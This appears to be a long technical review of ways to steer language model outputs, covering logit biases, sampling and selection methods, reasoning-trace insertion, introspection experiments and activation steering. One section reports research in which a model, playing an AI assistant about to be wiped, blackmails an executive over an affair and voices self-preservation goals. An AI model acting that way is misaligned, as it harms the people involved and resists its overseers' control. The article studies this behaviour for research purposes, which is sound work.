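The model supplies the first factor, and a separate predictor has to supply the second. Multiplying by the second factor is equivalent to adding ln p(c | x, w) to each token's logit. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the text will turn out polite with probability 0.1 after either of the first two and 0.8 after the third. The products are 0.067, 0.024 and 0.072, which rescale to 0.41, 0.15 and 0.44. The least likely token becomes the most likely because it is the only one that tends to lead to a polite text.

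With a perfect predictor, this procedure would be exact. When the factors for all the steps in a text are multiplied together, each p(c | x, w) cancels against the denominator of the next step. What remains is

p(text | c) = p(text) · p(c | text) / p(c | prompt)

This is the distribution that results from sampling complete texts from the model and discarding those without the concept. So, in principle, changing next-token probabilities alone is enough to sample the model's own texts about cats, or its own polite texts.

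Perfect guidance would also disturb the model very little. If 1% of a model's replies to some prompt mention cats, restricting it to those replies produces a divergence of −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, from the original model, however long the reply is. A constant bias adds divergence at every step. If the favoured tokens together have half the probability, a bias of 1.5 raises their share to 82%, which adds 0.22 nats. The total reaches 4.6 nats after 21 such tokens.

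The practical difficulty is the predictor, which has to estimate how a text will end from its first few words, for every candidate token. An and colleagues describe three systems published in 2021 that approximate it in different ways. FUDGE, by Yang and Klein, follows the formula most closely, using a classifier that predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have the desired attribute. GeDi, by Krause and colleagues, uses a second language model that can write in the style of each class, and treats a token as evidence for whichever class makes it more probable. DExperts, by Liu and colleagues, uses an "expert" model for the desired kind of text and an "anti-expert" for the opposite kind, and adds the difference between their logits to those of the main model. By Bayes' rule, that difference measures how much each token shifts the odds between the two kinds of text. All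 these systems need at least one extra trained model, and the quality of that model's predictions limits how well they can guide the text.

### SWAI: a bias from word counts

SWAI, which An and colleagues introduced in January 2026, replaces the trained predictor with a table of word statistics. The table starts from texts that people have already labelled, for example as elementary, intermediate or advanced. For each token, SWAI compares the odds of meeting it in the target class with the odds of meeting it in the other classes:

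s(w) = ln(odds of w in the target class) − ln(odds of w in the other classes)

Rare tokens can get extreme values of s by chance, so SWAI divides by the standard error:

z(w) = s(w) / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ count the token's occurrences in the target class and in the other classes. The full formulas also add a small smoothing term to each count. Suppose a word occurs 300 times in 100,000 tokens of elementary text and 200 times in 200,000 tokens of other text. Its odds are about three times as high in elementary text, so s is 1.10 and z is about 12. A word that occurs only 3 times in the elementary text and 2 times in the other text has the same s, but its z is only 1.2.

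The resulting tables are mostly unsurprising. "People", the full stop, "very" and "they" score highest for elementary writing, while "being", "as" and "by" indicate advanced writing. "Thanks", "help" and "please" are among the strongest signs of a polite request, and "why" is the strongest sign of an impolite one.

At each step, SWAI takes the 100 tokens with the highest logits, ranks them by z, and adds the same bias of 1.5 to the logits of the top 50. A token outside the top 100 receives no bias, however typical it is of the target class, which keeps "Thanks" from appearing where the model gives it a low probability. If the 50 tokens have a combined probability of 10%, the bias raises it to 33%.

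An and colleagues tested SWAI on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. The models rewrote news articles at one of three reading levels and online requests in a polite, neutral or impolite tone. GPT-4o then classified each output, and accuracy is the share that it assigned to the intended class. Random guessing would score about 33%. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a language model gives to each token of a text, so a higher value means less predictable text. These are the results for the 8B model:

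| Method | Reading level: accuracy | Reading level: perplexity | Politeness: accuracy | Politeness: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 12.0 | 56.7% | 18.6 |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 11.9 | 22.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 13.1 | 68.8% | 15.6 |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 8.9 | 77.2% | 25.9 |

On reading level, SWAI was far ahead of the alternatives and produced the most predictable text. On politeness, its perplexity was 25.9, compared with 18.6 for prompting, and its lead over DExperts was much smaller. The percentages for DExperts match whole numbers out of 77, which suggests a small test set, so an 8-point gap could be due to chance. The 1B model reached 71.1% on reading level and 79.2% on politeness, so the smaller model was worse at keeping to a reading level over hundreds of words but not at making a short request polite.

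Accuracy on the reading-level task depended on the size of the bias, δ. It was 64.7% at δ = 1.0, peaked at 84.5% at δ = 1.5 and was lower at 2.0 and 2.5. An and colleagues attribute the fall to tokens that are typical of the class but wrong for the context. The 84.5% is the best of four settings on the same task, so it probably somewhat overstates the accuracy a user would get on new material.

### Does the model just copy the source?

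If the source article in a rewriting task is already at the requested level, a model can score well by copying it, without any steering. An and colleagues state in their introduction that their analysis rules out this kind of copying, and two of their experiments are relevant to this claim.

In one test, they damaged the score table and left everything else the same. Shuffling the scores among the tokens lowered accuracy by 28 to 46 points on reading level and by 25 to 36 points on politeness. Using the wrong class's table lowered accuracy more. With the advanced table in place of the elementary one, accuracy on elementary texts fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. A model that only copied its source would have scored about the same with any table, so copying cannot explain most of the effect.

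In the other experiment, each model continued freely from only one or two opening sentences, so it had almost nothing to copy. GPT-4o judged 78.1% of the 8B model's continuations and 70.2% of the 1B model's to be at the intended reading level.

Neither experiment measures how much of the source's wording or meaning the rewritten texts keep. The sample outputs suggest the content can change a lot. Of three texts on the topic "Amazon", the elementary one is about deforestation, the intermediate one about the company's choice of name, and the advanced one about a dispute between environmentalists and capitalists. The elementary text also mentions other rainforests "in other parts of Africa". An 8B model can make such mistakes without any bias, but nothing in the score table would make them less likely.

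An and colleagues also found that SWAI raised the share of output words typical of the target class and lowered the share typical of the other classes, while prompting changed these shares very little. The researchers interpret the drop in the other classes as a sign of precise steering. But part of that drop occurs because probabilities add up to one, so a bias towards some tokens takes probability from the rest.

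### Weak prompts and a lenient judge

Both Llama models are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Asking them to "write at an elementary level" controls their output only weakly, so a large lead over prompting is unsurprising.

In An and Han's diffusion models, which had been trained on instructions, the logit bias nearly lost its advantage over prompting on politeness. On LLaDA-8B, the bias scored 64.0% and prompting 63.2%, a difference too small to be meaningful with 200 outputs. On Dream-7B, the bias scored 60.5% and prompting 52.6%. The bias kept a clear lead on reading level, with 56.5% against 34.9% on LLaDA and 65.5% against 30.5% on Dream.

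Instruction training may not be the only reason for the smaller gains. In a diffusion model, the bias acts on all blank positions at once and influences which the model fills first, so a favoured word can shape the text on both sides of it. An and Han argue that this lets small preferences build up in a way that left-to-right writing does not. They also used a different judge, GPT-5-mini.

The judges are a more serious weakness. The politeness instructions for GPT-4o list greetings, thanks and "please" as signs of politeness, and SWAI's table favours such words, so the politeness score partly measures whether the bias inserted the tokens it was designed to insert. For reading level, the instructions tell GPT-4o to choose the lower label if a text is too damaged to judge reliably, so some garbled outputs count as successes for the elementary class. In An and Han's tests, measured politeness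 accuracy kept rising as the bias grew stronger, even at settings where the text broke down into repetition.

People could recognise some of the differences. An and Han showed three annotators one diffusion-model output for each reading level and asked them to say which was which. The annotators labelled 92% of the elementary texts correctly, but only 57% of the intermediate and 60% of the advanced ones. Individual annotators' overall scores ranged from 48% to 90%.

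### Why style is easier to steer than content

Reading level, politeness and toxicity are properties of how a text is written, and they show up largely in its common words. An 800-token text gives the model 800 chances to choose a plainer word or end a sentence early. No single choice is decisive, and nearly any of them suits the topic, so favouring a fixed list of tokens works well.

An and Han found that the easiest classes to steer were those with the most distinctive vocabulary. Elementary writing has 23 tokens with a score above 5, and polite writing has 14. Two of the hardest classes, the intermediate reading level and the neutral tone, have none and one. Six classes are too few to establish a rule, and a class with obvious vocabulary is also easier for a judge to recognise. But the pattern is consistent with the bias working by adding recognisable words.

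The advanced class shows that word counts can affect grammar as well as vocabulary. Its strongest tokens include "being", "which", "while" and the ending "-ed". Once one of these is in the text, the model has to continue with a passive, a participle or a subordinate clause, so step 4 of the argument clearly holds here.

Changing next-word probabilities seems less suited to steering claims and answers. After "The capital of Australia is", the answer depends on the next word, and word counts from a corpus give no reason to prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney". A bias towards "Sydney" would make the name more frequent everywhere, including in the sentence "The capital is not Sydney". Texts for and against a policy mostly share their vocabulary, so a table built from them would make the topic's words more likely but hardly affect the conclusion. These points are inferred from how the method works, not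 from experiments. An and colleagues leave attributes that do not depend on particular words to future work.

Experiments on sentiment come closer to changing content, because a positive film review gives a different verdict from a negative one. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of making a model continue negative reviews in a positive tone, using 1,000 reviews cut off after 32 tokens. One method, language model arithmetic, adds and subtracts the output probabilities of differently prompted or trained models. On the chat version of Llama 2 7B, it succeeded in 48.4% of cases, compared with 52.8% for a plain prompt. On the base model, it did slightly better than the prompt, with 49.6% against 47.8%, but perplexity rose from 3.7 to 45.4.

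Output control can also lower a toxicity score by avoiding the subject. On prompts chosen because they invite abuse, language model arithmetic cut the toxicity score of the base model's replies from 0.41 to 0.21, more than any other method Zhang and colleagues tried. Many of the resulting replies were short and unrelated to the prompt, such as "What?", "Why?" and "Me too".

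## Can the choice of text change what the model represents next?

Favoring words typical of polite text can make a text more polite, but word counts provide no basis for favoring one conclusion over another. Software can also steer by having the model write several versions of the next sentence, keeping one that expresses the desired idea, and continuing from there. The kept sentence, like a single sampled token, changes later hidden states but not earlier ones.

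### One starting point, different decisions

Suppose software runs a model 100 times from the same unfinished text. Every run starts with the same hidden states, apart from tiny rounding differences. If some runs end in "yes" and others in "no", the random draws of tokens must have caused the difference.

Macar and colleagues studied such a case by having Qwen3-8B read a résumé for a mid-level IT post and decide whether to offer an interview. They ran many prompts 100 times each and kept eight that gave mixed answers, with an average of 46% in favour. Because they selected for mixed answers, the result does not show how often the decision is still open before the reasoning starts. For these eight prompts, however, the hidden states before the first word of reasoning contained at most a leaning towards one answer, since the same prompt led to both.

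To find which sentences changed the decision, the researchers generated 500 reasoning traces for each version of a résumé and restarted the model once from every sentence. They grouped similar sentences and measured how much the share of "yes" decisions changed when such a sentence appeared. For one résumé, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the share by 7.5 percentage points. For another, a remark that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. Most effects were below 3 points, even among the strongest sentences for each résumé.

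A "no" followed the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect of its own because the earlier text had already led to that answer. A single sentence therefore usually has little effect, and the one that sounds most conclusive may have the least.

### What selection costs

If a fraction p of a model's texts has some property, finding one takes 1/p draws on average. The number of draws needed varies a good deal, so finding one reliably takes more than 1/p. Keeping only such texts gives a distribution that diverges from the original model's by −ln p, the same as with perfect guided decoding.

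| Share of texts with the property | Average draws needed | Draws for a 99% chance of finding one | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 7 | 0.7 nats |
| 10% | 10 | 44 | 2.3 nats |
| 1% | 100 | 459 | 4.6 nats |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4,603 | 6.9 nats |

Each step down the last three rows adds 2.3 nats of divergence but multiplies the work by ten. A rare concept can therefore add little divergence and still take far too much work to find.

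Best-of-n sampling draws a fixed number of texts, scores them and keeps the best. To work out its cost, rank all the texts the model could write by their score, and let u be the share of the model's probability that lies below a given text. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has the density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 texts must all rank lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

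D = ∫ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Ties between scores reduce the divergence, so the formula gives an upper limit. The limit is 0.64 nats for the best of 4, 1.8 for the best of 16 and 3.6 for the best of 100. Choosing the best of 100 gives a smaller divergence than keeping only the 1% of texts with a property, because there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 texts has the property.

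Best-of-n sampling can make any kind of text at most n times as likely as before, because its density relative to the model's original distribution never exceeds n. If a model expresses an idea in one text out of a million, best-of-100 will express it in at most one out of 10,000.

Selecting one sentence at a time can require far fewer draws than selecting complete texts. Suppose all ten sentences of a text must have some property, and each sentence independently has a 10% chance of having it. On average, only one in ten billion complete texts will qualify, but selecting sentence by sentence takes an average of 100 sentence draws. The total divergence is 23 nats with either method.

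However, real sentences depend on one another, so an opening can have the property and still lead to text that has almost no good continuations.

### Aiming at the whole text

Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the risk of such dead ends by developing many partial texts at once. At intervals, a predictor estimates the probability that each text will have the property when finished. The software copies the promising texts and drops most of the others, and the model continues the remaining texts by ordinary sampling. Unlike guided decoding, this method selects whole stretches of text without changing the next-token probabilities.

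Suppose four partial texts have estimated probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The estimates add up to 0.8, so the first text should fill half of the four places in the next round and the second a quarter, which is two copies and one copy on average. Chance decides whether either of the other two is kept. At the next check, the software weights each text by its new estimate divided by its old one, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

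The last check tests for the property itself, so with enough partial texts, errors in the earlier estimates waste computation but do not distort the result, as long as no estimate wrongly rules a text out. If there are only a few partial texts, one early error can eliminate a whole line of argument, and the finished texts may all share the same opening.

Power sampling, as described in *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), raises the probability of every complete text to a power α and rescales, which makes likely texts even likelier. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens each next-token choice without regard to the text that follows.

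Suppose a model starts its answer with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. After A, it has six equally likely continuations, so each complete text has a probability of 0.1. After B, it has only one continuation, so that complete text has a probability of 0.4. Halving the temperature raises the chance of starting with A to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of the complete texts instead gives the six A texts a total weight of 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 and the B text a weight of 0.16, so the chance of starting with A falls to 27%.

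No program can list every possible text, so the sampler improves one text by repeated revision. In its simplest form, it picks a random point in the current text and lets the model rewrite everything after it. If the new version is more probable, the sampler keeps it. Otherwise, it accepts the new version with a probability of

(p(new) / p(old))^(α − 1)

With α = 4, the sampler would accept a new version one time in eight if it were half as probable as the old one. After enough revisions, the texts follow the sharpened distribution.

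Karan and Du report that power sampling, without any training, nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science questions, and beat it on some. The original models could evidently already produce the better answers, but rarely did so under ordinary sampling. Power sampling doesn't let the user choose a particular concept, though. It favours texts that the model rates as probable, so it improves answers only where the more probable answers are more likely to be correct.

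### Drawing a doubt or typing one in

All these methods select from text that the model writes itself. Typing in a sentence takes much less effort, and Macar and colleagues tested whether it works as well. In their blackmail scenario, adapted from Lynch and colleagues (2025), the model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. The emails show that the technology chief, Kyle Johnson, will wipe Alex at five o'clock and that he is having an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to expose the affair. A second scenario tests whether the model blows the whistle.

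The researchers inserted sentences that might change the outcome into reasoning traces. These sentences expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, mentioned consequences, suggested an alternative, called for a pause or questioned the approach. Some were written by hand, and others came from other models' traces or from the same model's traces in other runs. For comparison, they let the model write many candidates for the next sentence at the insertion point and used a semantic similarity measure to pick those that expressed the desired idea.

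The inserted sentences had little effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, usually close to zero. The resampled sentences had much larger effects. They eliminated the behaviour entirely for some targets, though the average reduction was smaller.

The gap is much smaller in the text immediately after the insertion. Macar and colleagues compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it, and recorded whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it without changing course or changed its plan:

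| Scenario and reaction | Sentence from other models | Handwritten | Same model, other run | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: ignored | 26.1% | 24.5% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
| Blackmail: acknowledged | 9.7% | 10.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
| Blackmail: plan changed | 64.2% | 64.7% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing: ignored | 25.7% | 14.0% | 17.8% | 7.1% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 3.8% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
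| Whistleblowing: plan changed | 70.5% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the model's plan almost as often as resampled ones did, but they had little effect on its final decision. One reason is that a general doubt can change what the model writes next without directing it away from blackmail. In one example, the model writes that only Kyle can start the wipe, and the researchers insert "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then turns from his passcode to how it could use his affair against him.

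### Could the starting points explain the difference?

A resampled doubt can only come from a point where the model sometimes writes a doubt, while a handwritten one can be inserted anywhere. If the model was already uncertain at those points, its reasoning may have been easier to redirect there, and part of the difference in effect between the two kinds of doubt may come from the text before the insertion rather than the inserted sentence.

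The paper's examples are consistent with this explanation. Several of the unsuccessful insertions follow a plain statement that the wipe needs Kyle's passcode. The resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" follows the suggestion that Kyle's lover might have the passcode, which is far-fetched enough to prompt an objection. But these are only a few examples, so they cannot show how the starting points differed across the full data.

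Choosing among draws at a single point cannot produce the same bias, which could only come from a difference between starting points. All the candidates at a single point come from the same hidden states, and the random number that selects one carries no information about those states. If the model writes a doubtful sentence in one run from that point and a confident sentence in another, the doubtful sentence is not evidence that the model was internally more doubtful in that run.

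Macar and colleagues ran their main experiment at the five points in each trace where resampling had changed the outcome most, but they found a similar pattern at random points. They also had an AI agent write sentences while it could see the model's token probabilities, and these sentences still worked less well than resampled ones. They conclude that matching the model's own distribution matters more than the probability of the individual tokens.

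The resampled sentences may also have more useful content. "That's speculative" rejects a particular idea, which "But I'm not sure" doesn't do. A fairer test would insert both kinds of sentence at the same points and leave out any point where the model produced no suitable candidate. The experiment is good evidence that selecting the model's own sentences can change its decisions, but weaker evidence that they work because the model wrote them.

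Results on mathematics problems were mixed. The model ignored 9.2% of handwritten insertions but 32.3% of resampled ones, and handwritten sentences also changed its plan more often (64.7% of cases against 55.1%). Resampled sentences still had the largest effect on a five-point scale, scoring 3.84 against 3.49 to 3.59 for the others. The researchers suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on context. "Check the sign in the last step" makes sense in almost any derivation, so a sentence from another source can fit as well as the model's own.

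### Ideas that return after removal

Removing a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model can express the idea again a few lines later. To measure this, Macar and colleagues cut a trace at a sentence, let the model continue and looked for the new sentence closest in meaning. If it was similar enough, they cut the trace there and repeated the process. They call the number of rounds in which the idea reappears the sentence's resilience.

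In this test on blackmail traces from four large reasoning models, statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind of statement. Sentences that formed a plan were harder to remove and had more influence on the outcome.

The researchers measured that influence by keeping only the continuations in which the idea never returned and computing the KL divergence between their outcomes and the original ones. For self-preservation, the divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. If the original chance of blackmail were 50%, a change to 52–54% would give a divergence of that size.

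This measure probably exaggerates the influence of plans. A continuation that never again mentions a blackmail plan will rarely end in blackmail, whatever made it change direction, so selecting such continuations partly selects for the outcome. The same bias makes the self-preservation result more convincing, since even continuations that never returned to the subject ended in much the same way. Macar and colleagues do not treat this result as proof that self-preservation plays no role, because a model could represent such a goal without writing it down.

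### Carrying a hint through text alone

The clearest evidence that an influence can act through the text comes from an experiment that removes a hint and keeps only the words it led the model to write. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of answers matching it by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

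They then put the first sentence of the trace after the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The model had no access to the hint or to any hidden state computed from it, so the hint could affect the answer only through the transplanted sentences. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer rose as they transplanted more of the trace, usually gradually.

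Part of this rise was bound to happen, because the researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, and a trace implies its conclusion more strongly as it gets closer to it. Traces that had reached the same wrong answer without a hint would have been a useful comparison. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary-looking sentences can carry a bias after its source is gone, and that the model does not immediately correct it.

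A hint may influence the model by changing how often it stops to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint. Macar and colleagues describe such traces as "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall, and each choice affects the next.

These transplanted sentences worked even though they also came from another context, while single transplanted doubts in the blackmail scenario had little effect, possibly because each hinted trace formed a continuous argument about the same question. Steering a conclusion may therefore require a whole line of reasoning that fits the context.

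### When the text and the hidden states disagree

Text that fits badly disturbs the model's next predictions, even when the model never remarks on it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had 19 open models answer simple factual questions while software replaced every "the" in their answers with an unrelated word, such as "scarf". Over the eight tokens after each replacement, the models' average surprisal, −ln p per token, was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in their normal answers. At the upper end, the typical probability of a token fell by about 40%.

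Three language models acting as judges found that between 62% and 97% of each model's answers became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Some answers recovered. When software put "canoe" at the start of an answer about Australia's capital, Gemma 4 31B produced "Canoeberra" and then corrected it to "Canberra", so the information needed for the right answer had survived the replacement. Fewer than one answer in a thousand stated that a word had been replaced, and comments on the odd word usually attributed it to a typo, a joke or a user mistake.

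Fluent inserted text can also leave a conflict inside the model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. They started its reply with the option it usually rejected. The Jacobian lens, which reads likely words from the middle layers, showed a strong signal for "BUT" just after the words "Option A" or "Option B". The signal was much weaker when they inserted the preferred option or a plain factual error.

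The written answer showed no such objection. In 88% of cases, the model argued for the inserted option, and in most of the others it stopped writing. When the insertion was a factual error or a preference that plainly did not suit the person described, the model argued for it only 3% of the time. The inserted choice therefore controlled the argument that followed, but signs of conflict remained in the hidden states. The readout does not show whether "BUT" influenced anything the model wrote.

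*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked directly, identified 9% to 35% of inserted texts that opposed its preferences and never mistook its own text for inserted text.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey tested what such answers depend on. He showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and put a random word, such as "bread", in its reply. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word. Normally, the model said it was an accident.

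In other trials, Lindsey added the concept vector for "bread" to the hidden states at the earlier sentence. The text was the same, but the model more often said it had meant the word, and it invented a reason. The vector for an unrelated word had less effect. Adding the "bread" vector only after the inserted reply, while the model read the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. How the model treats a word in its own reply therefore depends partly on earlier hidden states, which no later choice of text can change.

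Lindsey describes two ways a model could detect that a word was not its own. It could use an earlier representation of what it had been about to say, or work out again what it would have said after that sentence. The experiment seems to favour the first explanation but does not rule out the second. Working out the reply again also means attending to the hidden states at the sentence, which now contained "bread". The word would therefore look like a more natural reply even if the model had kept no earlier representation of what it was going to say.

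*Can LLMs Introspect?* gives reason to be careful with a model's reports about itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) asked four open models whether someone had altered their hidden states. The models often answered yes when only the wording of the prompt had pushed them towards a concept, so their reports may be responses to anything unusual. That alone would not explain Lindsey's result, because an unrelated concept should be at least as unusual as a matching one.

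*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) combined the two kinds of intervention in two very large open models. The researchers told each model that a researcher might inject a "thought", put a concept word such as "Bread" in its first reply, and asked whether it detected an injection. With the word alone, the models never reported one. When the researchers also added the matching vector, the models named the concept correctly much more often if the word was in the text. At one layer of Qwen3-235B, correct answers rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. That model's largest gain in detecting the injection was smaller, from 22.7% to 34.1%. In this setting, the word mainly affected which concept the model named, and the altered hidden states determined whether it reported an injection.

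## What can editing activations change that sampling cannot?

Sampling or inserting text can change a model's hidden states only through the tokens the model reads. Activation steering changes them directly, at any layer and position, so it can put a model into states that no text would produce. This doesn't necessarily give more control over the model's words, because different hidden states can lead to the same text.

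### Adding, clamping and rotating

The usual edit adds a multiple of a mean difference, h' = h + αv, and needs examples with and without the concept. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without such labels. It is a small network that researchers train on a model's hidden states. Its encoder turns a state h into a much longer list of feature activations z, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the state from that list:

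z = σ(h W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = z W_dec + b_dec

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses autoencoders in which σ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ, plus a penalty for each active feature, so the autoencoder represents each state with few features. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, such as baseball. Each feature f has a direction d_f, its row of the decoder matrix.

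Clamping sets one feature to a fixed value c, decodes the edited list and adds back whatever part of h the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. The other terms cancel, which leaves

h' = h + (c − z_f) d_f

With c = 10, clamping adds 8 units of d_f where the feature's activation is already 2, and 10 units where the feature is inactive. So clamping also adds d_f, but the amount depends on how active the feature already is.

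In the best-known example, from May 2024, Anthropic clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and briefly let the public use the modified model, called Golden Gate Claude. It brought the bridge into answers on almost any subject. When researchers asked the clamped model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. A logit bias towards "Golden" and "Gate" would make the name appear more often, but it would not favour that answer over other sentences containing the name.

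Adding a large vector also makes the hidden state longer. A method called COAST avoids this by rotating the state to a chosen angle from the concept direction, which keeps its length the same. For example, the state (3, 4) has length 5. Rotating it to 30° from the concept direction (1, 0) gives (4.33, 2.5), still of length 5. Adding a multiple of (1, 0) to reach the same angle gives (6.93, 4), which has length 8.

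### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost always leads to hidden states that no prompt can produce exactly. The intuition is that a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length has only finitely many possible prompts, and each prompt gives one hidden state per layer and position. These states are isolated points in a continuous space, so shifting one by a vector v is unlikely to produce another exactly.

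The proof compares the steered state on one prompt with the ordinary state on another. The squared distance between them, g, is a function of the model's parameters and is zero only when the states match. If the network uses smooth activation functions such as GELU, g is real-analytic, meaning a power series gives its exact value near every point. A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero, just as x² − 2 is zero at only two points. The proof therefore needs only one parameter setting where g is not zero to show that randomly drawn parameters produce a match with probability zero. The same holds across all pairs of prompts because there are finitely many.

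Trained parameters are not random, but Nikolaou and colleagues had already shown that training for a finite number of steps does not create such coincidences. Mishra and colleagues build on that result and cover three kinds of vector. Random vectors and mean differences almost surely produce no match. A vector can be designed to force a match at one token, but the states almost surely differ again at the next.

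To check this in practice, the researchers steered three small models, of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and tried to find prompts that would produce the same hidden states. Their search tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that reproduces the state, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered states, but on steered states it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When the researchers accepted the nearest token instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and that prompt produced unsteered answers.

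This search assumes a prompt of the same length, so another test used longer prompts with up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour. With 32 or more examples, the model often behaved as it did under steering, but its hidden states had moved further from the steered states.

The theorem concerns exact equality, so even shifting a state by a billionth of its length would make it unreachable, without any noticeable effect. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come. Their proof also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round them, though a test on a heavily rounded model gave similar results. The theorem does not show that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour, although they conclude this at one point. The experiment with 32 or more examples suggests that different states can produce similar behaviour.

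The theorem is about prompts, but it appears to apply to sampling too, although this is an inference and not a result from the paper. A prompt followed by sampled text is itself a sequence of tokens, and an unsteered model computes the same states from that sequence however the tokens were chosen. Any state the model can reach through sampling is therefore one that a prompt could also produce. Logit biases, selection among drafts and prefills only affect which of these states the model reaches, so none of them can reproduce a steered state exactly.

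They can reproduce the steered text, however. Suppose software runs a steered copy of a model next to the original and, at each step, adds to each logit of the original

ln p_steered(w) − ln p_original(w)

The original model then draws its tokens from exactly the steered probabilities, although its hidden states remain ordinary. So steering can produce new hidden states but not new texts. Its practical advantage is that a single vector can favour different tokens depending on the context, which a fixed logit bias cannot do.

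### Evidence and prior belief

If different states can lead to the same behaviour, steering should be able to replace some of the text in the context, and vice versa. Bigelow and colleagues propose a formula for this exchange. They treat the model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am answering as a narcissist". Examples in the context add evidence for it, and steering changes the prior, the belief before any evidence.

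By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing evidence equal the prior odds times a factor for the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Steering enters that sum as a constant if the log odds depend linearly on how far the hidden state points in the concept's direction, because adding m units of the direction then always adds the same amount. The result is

ln(odds) = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

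m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the log odds without steering or examples. The constants a and γ measure how strongly steering and examples act. The exponent 1 − α allows the last term to grow more slowly than N, as earlier work had found. If every example counted equally, the term would grow in proportion to N.

The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero. In an invented case where b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds reach zero at 36 examples without steering. Steering with strength 1 lowers the number to 16, strength 2 lowers it to 4, and strength −1 raises it to 64.

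The researchers tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. The model read up to 128 examples of answers in character and then said whether it agreed with a new statement. The persona would answer "Yes" to half the statements and "No" to the other half, so a general push towards "Yes" could not raise the average. The researchers fitted the formula's constants to some steering strengths, and it then predicted the average behaviour at other strengths with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which behaviour tips over.

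These correlations may slightly overstate the evidence for the theory. Behaviour changed along smooth S-shaped curves, so many other formulas with four adjustable constants would also predict it well between the tested strengths. The formula describes averages better than single answers, and fails when steering becomes too strong. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect.

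Sampled text also becomes context, so by the same logic each selected sentence that fits a concept should add evidence for that concept. Bigelow and colleagues did not test this, because they used ready-made examples. Mishra and colleagues object that text and steering cannot be the same mechanism, since they produce different hidden states. The two groups can both be right, because the formula predicts only how likely an answer is, and many different hidden states can give an answer the same probability.

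### Prompting usually steers better

In practice, a written instruction is often stronger than an activation edit. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the methods in *AxBench*, a benchmark of 500 concepts, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each method had to bring a concept into answers to unrelated requests. A language model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, dealt with the request, and was fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives zero.

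| Method | What it does | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction that a language model wrote | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and produce the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Adds the usual steering vector | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature | Adds the feature's direction | 0.165 |
| Probe | Adds the weights of a trained probe | 0.098 |

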